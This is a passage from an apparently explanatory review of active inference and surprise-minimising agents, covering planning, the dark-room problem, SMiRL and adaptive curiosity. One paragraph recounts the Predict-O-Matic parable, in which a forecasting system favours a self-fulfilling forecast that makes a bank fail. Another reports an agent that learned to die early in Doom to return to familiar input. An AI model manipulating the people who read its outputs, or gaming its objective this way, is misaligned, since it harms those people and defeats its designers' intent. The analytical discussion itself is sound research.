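Many of the agents still reached the goal because they chose each move by its total probability across all the sequences, rather than following the most likely sequence. Suppose each successful sequence has a probability of 0.10, one failing sequence that begins with a move to the left has 0.15, and the other 249 share the rest equally. The failing sequence is the most likely one, but three of the successful sequences begin by going right and three by going down, so each of these moves has a total probability of 0.36, compared with 0.21 for left. The agent therefore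 sets off in a useful direction without having settled on a route.

In individual agents, the probability of a wrong first or second move rose and fell in cycles, and when it rose far enough the agent failed the episode. Torresan and colleagues attribute the drops in performance to these cycles. They also see a benefit, because an agent that tries an unfamiliar sequence of moves learns where it leads and stops overrating it. The risk term can therefore make an agent explore, even though it is in the formula to represent the goal.

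The guided agents explored less and learned less about the grid. Those with sharp intermediate goals found one successful route and kept to it, while the unguided agents eventually discovered all six and formed more accurate beliefs about what each action does from different squares. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unguided agents might cope better if something blocked a path, but they did not test this. Because every episode began in the same corner, a fixed sequence of moves would have earned the same perfect score as the best agents. The unguided agents failed more often, but they give better evidence of pursuing a goal because they reached the same square by different routes.

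### Working backwards from the goal

An agent can score every sequence of moves on a 3×3 grid, but longer tasks have too many sequences for this. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) proposed a shortcut they call inductive planning. The designer specifies a hidden state that the agent intends to reach, and the agent works backwards from it to rule out moves.

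The agent begins by marking the intended state. It then marks every state from which a single action can lead there, then every state from which a single action can lead to one of those, and so on until it has marked the state it is in. If this takes n rounds, the goal is n moves away, and the next move must lead to a state that was already marked after n − 1 rounds. The agent adds a large penalty H to any action that leads elsewhere:

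P(action) ∝ exp(−G − H)

Among the actions without a penalty, expected free energy G decides as before.

For example, an agent might be at square 2 of a five-square corridor with the goal at square 5. Working back from the goal, the agent marks square 4 in the first round, square 3 in the second and square 2 in the third, so the goal is three moves away. Squares 3, 4 and 5 were already marked after two rounds, so moving to square 3 carries no penalty, while staying at square 2 or going back to square 1 does.

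The calculation takes little computing power because it checks only whether a move is possible, without averaging over everything that might happen. For the same reason, the agent must start with a fairly precise model of what its actions do and an exact goal. It also treats an unreliable move as possible if the chance of success exceeds a set threshold. The idea of working backwards comes from dynamic programming, a set of methods from the 1950s for finding the best series of decisions.

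Friston and colleagues tried inductive planning in a maze of 100 squares, some white and some black. The agent could sense only the colour of the square it was on, and it preferred white. It first explored for 256 steps, choosing moves for the information they would give it, and avoided revisiting squares until it had visited them all. The researchers then gave it a location to reach. With a mild preference for white, it took a short cut across one black square. With a strong preference, it found a route of about 20 steps that stayed on white squares.

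The agent's behaviour nearly meets two of the tests of goal-directedness. After its preferences changed and the direct route became unacceptable, the agent reached the same place by another route without relearning the maze. A full devaluation test would have changed the value of the destination itself. The evidence also consists of single illustrative runs.

The other task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving pieces between pegs to reach a target arrangement. This version had four coloured balls on three pegs, which gives 360 arrangements. Friston and colleagues set 100 problems and allowed 12 moves for each. Two agents had already learned which moves were possible, and both looked only one move ahead when calculating expected free energy. One was given the target as a preferred outcome, and the other as an intended state for inductive planning.

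The agent without inductive planning solved no problem that needed five or more moves. It could make some progress because it preferred arrangements that looked more like the target. But longer problems can require undoing part of what already looks right, and an agent that judges only the next arrangement has no reason to do that. The agent with inductive planning solved all 100 problems, including some that needed eight or more moves. With five possible actions at each move, an exhaustive search would have had to score 390,625 sequences of eight moves.

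The problems had different targets, so success required more than repeating one learned series of moves. A search method made the difference, but it would work equally well in an agent that doesn't use free energy. With 360 known arrangements and a known target, an ordinary computer search also finds the shortest solution. Nine of the thirteen authors belonged to VERSES, a company that develops active inference software.

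### Comparisons with reinforcement learning in simple games

These grids and puzzles show that active inference agents can reach a goal, but not whether they do so better than agents built with other methods. Sajid, Ball and Friston compared active inference with reinforcement learning in *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared* (2019), and other researchers soon tried active inference on standard benchmarks. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reviews this work, most of it from 2018 to 2021, and concludes that active inference often performed about as well as classical reinforcement learning.

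In many of these studies, the agent received a reward. Torresan and colleagues point out that researchers who apply active inference to larger problems commonly include the environment's reward signal among the agent's observations and make high reward the preferred observation. Such an agent needs no separate mechanism for reward, but its goal still comes from the environment's reward signal, as in reinforcement learning.

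This is also true of AXIOM, an agent that Heins and colleagues (2025) built to learn simple video games quickly. AXIOM divides the picture into objects and learns how each kind of object moves and what happens when objects meet. Its model of the game also includes the reward. To choose an action, it simulates possible futures and scores them by predicted reward and by information gain about the model.

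The researchers tested it on ten games with 10,000 steps of play in each, and repeated every run ten times. The rules of these games stay the same, but balls and other objects move even when the agent does nothing, so the environment is less static than a maze. They compared it with BBF, which learns from experience without building a model of the world, and DreamerV3, which builds one. Both reinforcement learning methods are strong at learning from few steps. The table gives the average total reward.

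| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

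AXIOM had a higher average than both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games, by a very wide margin in Gold and Hunt, and tied with one of them in two. Heins and colleagues report a lower average for AXIOM than for either of the other systems in Cross and Drive, although they also write that it did at least as well as both in every game. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million adjustable parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

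The last column fits the theory poorly. AXIOM had a higher average without information gain in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity sometimes drew the agent to informative situations where it lost points. Curiosity helped in Bounce, where the agent earned reward sooner. In most of these games, the agent seems to have come across enough reward without looking for information.

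AXIOM's advantage over reinforcement learning is speed. BBF and DreamerV3 did eventually improve in the games where they had seemed no better than chance after 10,000 steps. AXIOM also had built-in assumptions about objects that suit games made of coloured shapes, and Heins and colleagues name these hand-made assumptions as its main limitation. The lead authors work for VERSES, and the team designed the games as well as the agent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that it helps to know the world consists of objects than that minimising free energy is better than maximising reward.

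*AXIOM* tested how an agent recovers from disturbance by changing the shape or colour of the objects halfway through the game Explode. New shapes made little difference to the agent's score. When the colours changed, the agent treated the objects as new, and its score dipped while it relearned how they moved, then recovered. However, these changes affected what the agent saw and did not block its way to a goal.

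### Learning to reach a goal that is hard to find

Information gain should matter more when the agent is unlikely to find the goal by accident. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, tested this on four control tasks: the mountain car, swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there, swinging the tip of a two-jointed arm (the acrobot) above a line, and moving a cart so that a hanging pole swings upright and stays up. The car, pendulum, arm and pole all start at rest at the bottom, and the reward is the same everywhere except near the goal.

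The agent began with no data and an untrained neural network as its model of the world. It planned 40 steps ahead and replanned after every step. Nuijten and de Vries turned the reward function into the agent's preference distribution by making the probability of each observation proportional to the exponential of its reward. This made an observation at the goal about 7 nats less surprising than one elsewhere. The agent therefore had its preferences from the start, but had to learn how to reach the observations it preferred.

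For comparison, the researchers tested several reinforcement learning methods with the same reward. The strongest was PETS, which trains several neural networks to predict what will happen and picks actions by simulating their results. They also gave PETS an exploration bonus for situations where its networks' predictions differed, and chose the best bonus size for each task. The next table shows the share of time spent at the goal in the tenth episode, after 3,000 to 5,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

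| Task | Active inference | Same agent without information gain | PETS with best bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart and pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

Without information gain, the agent did worse than random actions on three of the tasks. If the goal is more than 40 steps away, every future the agent can simulate looks equally bad, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another and stays near the start. On the acrobot, this version had visited only 0.2 per cent of the possible situations by the tenth episode, compared with 17 per cent for the full agent. Both versions found the goal on the cart and pole because the light pole often swings through the upright position by chance, so information gain was unnecessary there, as in most of the AXIOM games.

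On the pendulum task, the agent first explored and then pursued the goal. After one episode, the typical information gain was 0.105 nats in situations the agent had not visited and 0.038 nats in those it had. The agent went to the unvisited situations, where the pendulum moves fast, and this gave the pendulum the energy to swing higher. As the model improved, the information gain shrank everywhere. Once the agent's simulated futures reached the upright position, its preference became the main influence on its actions.

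The strength of the preference matters as well as its content. When the preference was ten times weaker relative to information gain, the agent met the success criterion in only four of six runs with the pendulum and two of six with the cart and pole, because it kept exploring in the other runs. Strengthening the preference up to tenfold did not hurt performance on the three tasks tested. The designer therefore has to set both the goal and its balance with exploration, much as a designer of PETS has to set the exploration bonus. But one setting of this balance worked for all four tasks, while the best bonus for PETS varied from 0 to 10.

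The active inference agent's lead over reinforcement learning holds mainly for rewards that are hard to find. When the reward grew steadily towards the goal, PETS succeeded in six of ten runs on the pendulum and seven of ten on the cart and pole, while the active inference agent succeeded in ten and nine. These differences could be due to chance. The version without information gain succeeded in all twenty runs. When the researchers put walls close to the cart, no method succeeded, because the agent's smooth model could not represent a collision. Nuijten and de Vries, who are also affiliated with the company Lazy Dynamics, call their results a proof of concept.

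Time spent at the goal is a poor measure for the mountain car, because a car that rolls over the hilltop gets stuck at the edge of the track, which counts as being at the goal. Even random actions kept it there 32 per cent of the time. Nuijten and de Vries had originally planned to count how many runs reached the goal at least once, but changed the measure after seeing the results. By the original count, the active inference agent succeeded in all ten runs and the version without information gain in none. After ten more runs each, the totals were 20 out of 20 for the active inference agent and 10 out of 20 for PETS with its bonus. The active inference agent usually reached the goal within its first episode. Unlike the 2009 car, it had to learn for itself to back away first.

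The agent's time at the goal then fell from 66 per cent in the second episode to 38 per cent in the tenth. The preference the researchers wrote for it peaks at the near edge of the goal region, on a slope just below the hilltop. As the agent became more skilled, it tried to stop at exactly that point instead of rolling over the top and resting at the edge of the track.

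## What does an agent do if it is given no preferred outcome?

The agents in the mazes and control tasks headed for particular places because a designer had specified what they should expect or prefer. The theory seems to imply that an agent without such instructions should find somewhere uneventful and stay there. Critics call this the dark-room problem. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly debated it through thought experiments, but researchers have also built agents with no preferred outcome and observed what they do.

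### The dark-room objection

Suppose an agent can live in either of two rooms. In the lit room it sees one of eight equally likely sights at each step, and in the dark room it always sees the same blackness. If the agent's model of both rooms is accurate, its surprise at each step is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, in the lit room and zero in the dark room. Further learning can't reduce the surprise in the lit room, because the sights are random. An agent that only minimises surprise should therefore go into the dark room and stay there.

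Hunger, most people's first answer, cannot by itself explain why the agent gets up to eat, because hunger that an agent expects is not surprising. *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone's 2020 restatement of the objection, quotes the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that someone lying in the dark can predict their hunger perfectly well, since it will get worse and worse until they die.

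Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, distinguishes three objections that share a name. The first is that an agent that minimises surprise ought to avoid all stimulation. The second is that the principle seems too limited to explain play and exploration. The third is that the theory may no longer rule anything out if evolution can give each animal whatever expectations its behaviour requires.

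An agent with no preferred outcome does not always seek the dark room. An agent that uses expected free energy can have a flat preference distribution, C, giving darkness and each of the eight sights a probability of 1/9. The expected surprise under C is then 2.20 nats a step in both rooms, so actions differ only in information gain. The agent explores until it has nothing left to learn, and then has no reason to choose one room over the other. The dark-room objection applies to an agent that has no separate C and scores each observation by its probability under the agent's ordinary model.

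### Expecting the light to be on

Defenders of the theory usually reply that surprise depends on the agent's model, and that most animals do not expect to live in the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the problem a misapprehension for this reason. Suppose the agent's model gives light a fixed probability of 0.99, shared equally among the eight sights. Surprise is then 4.61 nats per step in the dark room and 2.09 in the lit room, so the agent leaves the dark room even though nothing there changes.

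*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents this reply as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). The physicist says that the objection confuses the entropy of an agent's sensations, which is lowest in the dark, with their average surprise under the agent's model, which can be high there. Animals that evolved in caves have models that predict darkness, and they do stay in the dark.

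The theorist answers that an agent with no preferred outcome could do almost anything, and gives the example of four imaginary camera robots filming a football match. All four minimise surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently. A pink blob then appears in the corner of each robot's picture. One robot compares the blob with the usual colours of solid objects in a stadium, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another uses only the statistics of the image, finds nothing unusual and does nothing. A third expects every patch of colour to have a texture, so it moves away and ends up in front of a tartan flag. The fourth flees because it has enough information about football to recognise the blob as an elephant on the pitch.

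The physicist replies that evolution, or a designer, will select the robot whose model has the lowest average free energy in its surroundings. The philosopher objects that a wood contains many species, all of which survive, and doubts that the principle can show which is best. The physicist concedes that part of the argument is a tautology, because agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently. He maintains, however, that free energy explains how agents keep to those states.

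The 2012 reply explains why an animal with a given model leaves the room. But the 0.99 in the example has the same function as the high probability of food in the two-door example, so the reply assumes the goal and leaves its origin to evolution. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explicitly adds prior preferences to solve the dark-room problem, and notes that a bat's preferences might be different.

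The reply also works only if the expectation stays fixed. Suppose the agent estimates the probability of light by counting, and has so far seen light 99 times and darkness once. Its first step in the dark still produces 4.61 nats of surprise. But after 12 steps in the dark, it finds another moment of darkness less surprising than any particular sight in the lit room. Over 1,000 steps, its total surprise is about 330 nats in the dark room and about 2,080 in the lit one. An agent that learns this way has more reason to enter the dark room the further ahead it looks.

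Sun and Firestone doubt that people's expectations about themselves are fixed in the way the theory requires. One candidate is "I drink water when I'm thirsty", but people stop drinking if they learn the water is unsafe, or if they are fasting or on hunger strike. Adding an exception for each case turns the expectation into a description of what people do. It also doesn't explain where the exceptions come from, since people have to learn the rules of a fast.

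Sun and Firestone compare the reply with an argument that the behaviourist B. F. Skinner made in the 1950s. Skinner held that reinforcement explains all behaviour, and the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed to activities that nobody rewards, such as talking to oneself. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to the reply. If people leave dark rooms because they predict they will not stay in them, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds, no behaviour could count against the theory.

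This criticism is strongest when the only evidence for an expectation is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A physiologist can measure the temperature a mammal's body maintains, then use it to predict how the animal will behave in a cold room it has never entered. No comparable measurement exists for an expectation of giving to charity.

### Leaving the room to learn

Another reply appeals to curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent must reduce its uncertainty about the world to keep its prediction error low over a long period. Leaving the room raises its prediction error at first, but what it learns outside lets it predict better later. They express this through the information term in expected free energy.

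This reply, unlike the appeal to fixed expectations, does not specify an outcome in advance, so it could in principle explain exploration without assuming a goal. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth and colleagues write that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics and is not an ad hoc addition. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2020 analysis that traced the term to how theorists had defined expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley wrote that analysis and also co-wrote *Curious Inferences*.

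As with the clue and the doors, an agent that minimises long-run surprise alone benefits from exploring only if it can use what it learns. In the two-room example it cannot, because nothing outside makes the eight sights more predictable and the dark room is already perfectly predictable. Exploring would help if, for instance, the dark room were likely to flood and the agent could find a drier one. If there is something to learn outside, the information term makes the agent leave the dark room whether or not it is likely to flood. But once the agent has learned everything it can, the term gives it no reason to stay out.

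Sun and Firestone had anticipated this kind of answer and objected that people also dance, read poetry and ride roller coasters. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain such things in detail. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, such as those of eye movements, and not as a hypothesis that could itself turn out false.

### Confident expectations as goals

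Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark propose in *Controlled Optimism* that an expectation's precision determines whether it leads to action or is revised. In the earlier example, the agent feels its elbow at 60°, with a standard deviation of 10°, but expects 90°. If the expectation has a standard deviation of only 1°, the agent believes its elbow is at 89.7° and pulls hard to make this true. If the expectation's standard deviation is 100°, the agent believes its elbow is at 60.3° and pulls a hundredth as hard.

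On this view, a goal is an optimistic expectation that the agent holds with high precision. An animal keeps expecting adequate blood sugar during a famine, so it looks for food. Van de Cruys and colleagues also cite placebo treatments, in which a confident expectation of relief reduces pain, and the effect changes when experimenters manipulate the patient's confidence.

On this account, expectations get their precision from several sources. Some bodily expectations have it from birth. Other expectations gain it when the agent repeats an action, as in a habit, or when a child adopts them from a parent. An agent also adopts a goal more readily when it is reducing its errors faster than it expected, which gives it a reason to prefer rich surroundings to dark ones. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have more precision than bodily ones. This answers the objection about fasting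 better than a fixed rule with a list of exceptions, because the expectation of drinking stays in the model but loses influence.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone reply with a modified room that has a drip supplying the right nutrients and a thermostat keeping the temperature comfortable, so every bodily expectation comes true. They think most people would still leave. Optimistic expectations about friends and hikes would make them leave, but what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. One person hopes for a feast, while an ascetic hopes for a day of solitary meditation. Sun and Firestone conclude that adding optimistic expectations brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace.

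Critics of the idea that expectations fulfil themselves also point to pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may bring less money and ask friends to intervene. If the idea were right, this person should drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, should encourage them. Similarly, expecting a stock market crash doesn't make anyone try to cause one.

Van de Cruys and colleagues could say that only precise expectations about the body's own movements engage the muscles, so a general forecast about the evening need not make anyone reach for a glass. But something must then determine which forecasts become expectations of movement, and in ordinary psychology a desire does that. Precision could do it instead if researchers could measure precision separately from the behaviour, as the placebo experiments try to do. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that the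 theory makes specific predictions once someone has specified the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. Their account describes how goals change and compete, but it assumes that the agent already has some.

Sun and Firestone also complain that Seth and colleagues never say how long the long run is. For an agent like the one that learned by counting, which room is better depends on that length. They add that a terminally ill person may finally take an exciting trip, even though little time remains for better predictions to be useful.

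### Speed and accuracy

Klein (2020), in an unpublished letter titled *Predictive Processing*, sides with Sun and Firestone but makes a different argument. Suppose someone opens the front door and sees an elephant. In the version of the theory that Klein attacks, the higher levels of the brain receive only the error in their prediction. If the error signal shows only that the prediction was wrong, the brain has to try one guess after another. If the signal is detailed enough to identify the elephant at once, sending it saves nothing over sending the whole picture. Correcting errors therefore takes either time, which an animal facing a lion has little of, or signalling capacity.

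Klein accepts that the trade-off is sometimes worthwhile, as in controlling movement, where copies of motor commands let the brain respond sooner. His argument is about whether a brain has the resources to run all its motivation on prediction errors. It would apply equally to agents that are given their goals and agents that develop their own.

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, trace the paradox to the assumption that an agent's model ought to be accurate. They explore the paradox with a simulated agent and argue that active inference does not need accurate models. Their *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019) describes "action-oriented" models, which can be rough approximations or simple links between sensation and movement.

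A model can drive action because it is wrong. If an agent acts to make its predictions true, and its model predicts that every room drifts towards 20 °C by itself, the agent will heat a cold room and cool a hot one. With an accurate model, it would predict the cold and leave the heating off. This explains how a very simple agent can have a goal without representing it separately, and it fits the earlier simulation in which an agent kept moving in loops through surroundings where all movement died away. But a model can be wrong in many ways, so something still has to select the error that keeps the agent warm.

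In every reply except the appeal to curiosity, the goal lies in the agent's expectations and comes from evolution, upbringing or a designer. The theorist in the 2012 conversation hoped that simulations would eventually settle the argument. Later researchers built agents that provide evidence about whether the surroundings can supply the goal, a possibility that is missing from most of the replies.

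### An agent that seeks the familiar

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), short for surprise minimising reinforcement learning, describes an agent that starts with no preferred outcome and tries only to make its present situation resemble what it has already seen. Real environments are rarely stable, because weather, decay and other agents keep disturbing them, so an agent must act if it is to keep its input predictable. The version of the paper published in 2021 tests this approach in simulated games and on simulated robots.

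Each episode, such as one game, begins with an almost empty record. After every action, the agent does the following:

1. It observes the new state and calculates how probable that state is under a density model, which summarises the states it has seen so far in the episode.
2. It receives a reward equal to the logarithm of that probability, which is the surprise with its sign reversed.
3. It adds the new state to its record and fits the density model again.
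4. It chooses its next action using the current state, the parameters of the density model and the number of steps so far.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then improves the agent's policy over many episodes, so that it collects more of this reward.

In the falling-block game Tetris, for example, the density model stores how often each square of the board has contained a block, and treats the squares as independent. If a square was full in two of the last ten boards, its probability of being full is 0.2. Leaving it empty contributes ln 0.8, or −0.22, to the reward, and filling it contributes ln 0.2, or −1.61. The total reward is the sum over all squares.

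The policy needs the density model as an input because the same board can be familiar in one episode and strange in another. This input also lets the policy account for how its actions will change what counts as familiar. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot standing outside in changeable weather. If it builds a shelter, the inside is unfamiliar at first, but each moment spent there makes the next less surprising. A policy that maximised only the next reward would keep the robot outside.

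SMiRL resembles the agent that learned about darkness by counting, but its record restarts with each episode, so it does not carry over a preference formed in an earlier one.

### Tetris, Doom, robots and a haunted house

The Tetris board was 4 squares wide and 10 high, with pieces made of three squares. After training, SMiRL played almost perfectly and did not lose, matching an agent that Berseth and colleagues had trained directly to avoid losing. Clearing rows keeps the board low and similar to boards the player has already seen, whereas letting the pile grow keeps producing new ones. Two agents that sought novelty did worse as training went on, because they made increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows.

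In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies threw fireballs and SMiRL learned to dodge them. An explosion changes much of the image on screen, so avoiding damage also keeps the agent's input familiar.

In the robot tasks, a simulated two-legged figure learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff it was sliding towards, to jump forward on a treadmill moving backwards, and to stay on a narrow pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes hit it. Agents that sought novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, which let them fall in more varied ways. SMiRL alone did not learn a good walking gait on the treadmill, but it did with an added reward for novelty.

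In the harder haunted house task, enemies chased the agent through a building with a safe room at the far end, and the doors on the way were in different places in each episode. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the safe room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting places the agent had rarely been, the agent learned to search for the doors. It accepted more surprise early in the episode in return for much less once it was safe. The agent could therefore pursue a distant predictable state after training, but it needed the novelty bonus to discover it.

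SMiRL passes some of the tests of goal-directedness in these tasks. On the pedestal it recovers from disturbance, and in the haunted house it reaches the same room by different routes. It received no reward for balancing or escaping. But before training began, Berseth and colleagues had to make two changes that remove part of the dark-room problem.

In Doom, the agent at first learned to get killed as soon as possible, because the next game would return it to a familiar starting position. Early death was its version of the dark room, so the researchers switched on "god mode", in which the player cannot die. In Tetris, they worried that the agent would end the game quickly by stacking pieces in a single tower, which keeps most of the board unchanged. Every step in Tetris adds some surprise and none reduces the total, so a short game can produce less surprise overall than a long one played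 well. The researchers therefore let the episode continue after a loss, with a cleared board and the same record of past states.

The researchers ran the robot tasks with fixed-length episodes to check whether the result depended on episodes ending at a fall. SMiRL still reduced falls on the cliff and the pedestal, but learning became difficult on the treadmill.

The agent's behaviour also depends on what the designer lets it observe. Berseth and colleagues note that adding or removing a kind of observation changes what surprises the agent, and suggest that designers could specify tasks this way. The theorist's four camera robots are another example of this dependence. A SMiRL agent that could not observe the fireballs would have no reason to dodge them, unless they changed something else it could see.

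A designer can also put a goal into the agent's record. Berseth and colleagues started some Tetris episodes with a record of boards they wanted to see, such as a checkerboard pattern, and the agent built similar patterns. The record served as a preference distribution. An agent that kept its record for its whole lifetime could acquire preferences from its own history.

### Fixed and unstable environments

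SMiRL can learn something useful in Tetris because the board fills up unless the player acts. Berseth and colleagues call such environments unstable. To measure instability, they compared how varied the visited states were under random actions, SMiRL, and RND, a policy that seeks novelty. The table gives the entropy of the states that RND and SMiRL visited, minus the entropy under random actions. The last column is the sum of the two differences, and a negative sum indicates an unstable environment. The first three rows are tasks that SMiRL trained on, and the rest are Atari games.

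| Game | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

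In Tetris, random play already produces nearly as much variety as the novelty seeker can, and SMiRL can reduce it a good deal. In Berzerk, random play produces little more variety than SMiRL does, so SMiRL has little to gain by learning, but the novelty seeker can find much more. Berseth and colleagues report that most Atari games lack the large negative total, and they expect SMiRL to play most of them poorly. A maze is an even clearer case, because the walls don't move and an agent that stands still gets perfectly repetitive input without learning the way to the exit.

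The total is only a rough guide. In Gravitar, SMiRL reduced the entropy by a large amount, 26.5, but the total is positive because the novelty seeker raised the entropy by even more. In River Raid, SMiRL ended up with more varied states than random play, so it failed at its own objective. A player can also reduce variety without playing well. In Assault, SMiRL hid on the left of the screen, though it became good at shooting ships from there.

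Without a preferred outcome, the same agent learns to balance, dodge or stand still, depending on which behaviour keeps its surroundings predictable. This helps to explain when such an agent acts and when it stays still, which the dark-room debate left open. In Tetris, the agent appears to have the goal of clearing rows because the game keeps dropping pieces. If the pieces stopped, it would have no reason to do anything.

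### Choosing between seeking and avoiding surprise

Since avoiding surprise works in Tetris and seeking it works in a maze, several researchers have tried to combine the two objectives. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, including Berseth, 2024) describes two earlier attempts that alternated between them at fixed intervals. One, from 2021, set a surprise-minimising player against a surprise-maximising one. The other, from 2022, gave a single agent separate skills for each objective. The 2024 paper instead lets the agent choose which objective to pursue.

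Their agent first measures how varied its states are when it acts at random. At the start of each episode, it decides whether to seek or avoid surprise for the whole episode. Afterwards it compares the entropy of the states it visited, H, with the entropy under random actions:

score = |H − H(random)| / H(random)

A multi-armed bandit algorithm, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, then favours the objective with the higher score while still trying the other occasionally. For example, if random actions give an entropy of 10, reducing it to 8 scores 0.2 and raising it to 15 scores 0.5, so the agent will mostly seek surprise. The idea is that a large change in either direction shows that the agent can control its surroundings.

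In a maze, the agent that only avoided surprise stood still. The agent that only sought surprise found the exit, as did the adaptive agent, which learned to seek surprise. In Tetris, the adaptive agent learned to avoid surprise and survived as well as the agent that only avoided it. Both agents did better than one rewarded for clearing rows.

The most informative results come from a game called Butterflies, where the agent moves around a grid and can catch butterflies that move at random. Catching one removes a source of unpredictable movement, so an agent that minimises surprise hunts them and an agent that maximises surprise avoids them. On a 32 by 32 grid, the adaptive agent chose to minimise surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. On a 10 by 10 grid, it chose to maximise surprise and learned to avoid them, although even an agent acting at random caught most of them there.

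The agent does this because of how it is scored. When butterflies are crowded together, random movement already catches many, so the agent can produce a larger change by dodging them. Hugessen and colleagues confirmed this by varying the number of butterflies on the large grid. The agent dodged them when they were very common, caught almost all of them when they were very rare, and switched between the two at intermediate numbers. They conclude that the adaptive agent earns high rewards in all of these specially designed environments, but the small grid is an exception. The agent looks for whatever it can control most, which is not always the task an observer has in mind.

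Other games show the same limitation. In a simplified version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the adaptive agent did about as well as one that received the game's reward, and it also did well in Breakout. But in simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent trained on the reward visited states about as varied as those a random player visited, so controlling entropy gave little guidance about how to play there. In the original Freeway, where the agent sees the screen image, the surprise minimiser scored zero.

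*Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared simulated agents with real mice facing a predator. The mice often paused before entering a new area or when they could not see the predator. The researchers added SMiRL's objective to a reinforcement learning agent to try to reproduce this, but the agent still didn't wait at the entrance. They attribute this to SMiRL penalising surprise everywhere, not just in dangerous places. They weakened the test by using prediction error instead of SMiRL's measure of surprise. Their printed reward formula also has the wrong sign, so taken literally it would reward surprise.

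*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) set a stricter target, which is that a single agent should succeed in both the maze and Butterflies with the same objective and settings, without anyone choosing whether it should seek or avoid surprise. The paper proposes rewarding information gain, which separates movement the agent can learn to predict from random movement. This returns to the curiosity that Seth and colleagues recommended, and the designer again supplies it as part of the objective.

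### Making predictions come true

An agent's surroundings can also include other agents of the same kind. In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors by Minimizing Surprise* (2014), Heiko Hamann gave each robot in a simulated swarm two small neural networks, one to choose its movements and one to predict its next sensor readings. An evolutionary algorithm selected the pairs of networks that predicted best, regardless of what the robots did. The swarms still developed collective behaviours such as gathering together and spreading out. Both make sensor readings easy to predict, because a robot in a tight cluster keeps sensing neighbours and one in a scattered swarm senses none. Kaiser and Hamann later extended the method to robots that assemble into patterns, and tested it on real robots in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2022). The patterns depended partly on how crowded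 the robots were, and the researchers could influence them by fixing some of the predictions in advance. Fixing predictions again supplied something close to a preferred outcome, whereas nobody had chosen the patterns that formed when all the predictions were free.

A predictor may not need a body to affect what it predicts. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine trained only to make accurate forecasts, and the worry that its forecasts will influence the people who read them. Suppose that a bank fails 30 per cent of the time if the machine announces a 30 per cent risk, but 95 per cent of the time if it announces 95 per cent, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts are accurate, but the machine's average surprise is 0.61 nats with the first and 0.20 with the second. Training that moves each forecast towards what happened afterwards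 would leave either one in place. Training that compares versions of the machine and keeps the one with the least surprise would favour the version that announces 95 per cent, which makes the bank more likely to fail.

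## Can an agent acquire goals from what it is used to?

SMiRL restarts its record of familiar states with each episode, but an agent that kept its record could carry preferences from its past into new situations. In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) built such an agent, a simulated infant that starts with no preferences. It learns how often it has had each sensation, treats the frequent ones as preferred, and acts to experience them again.

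### The self-prior

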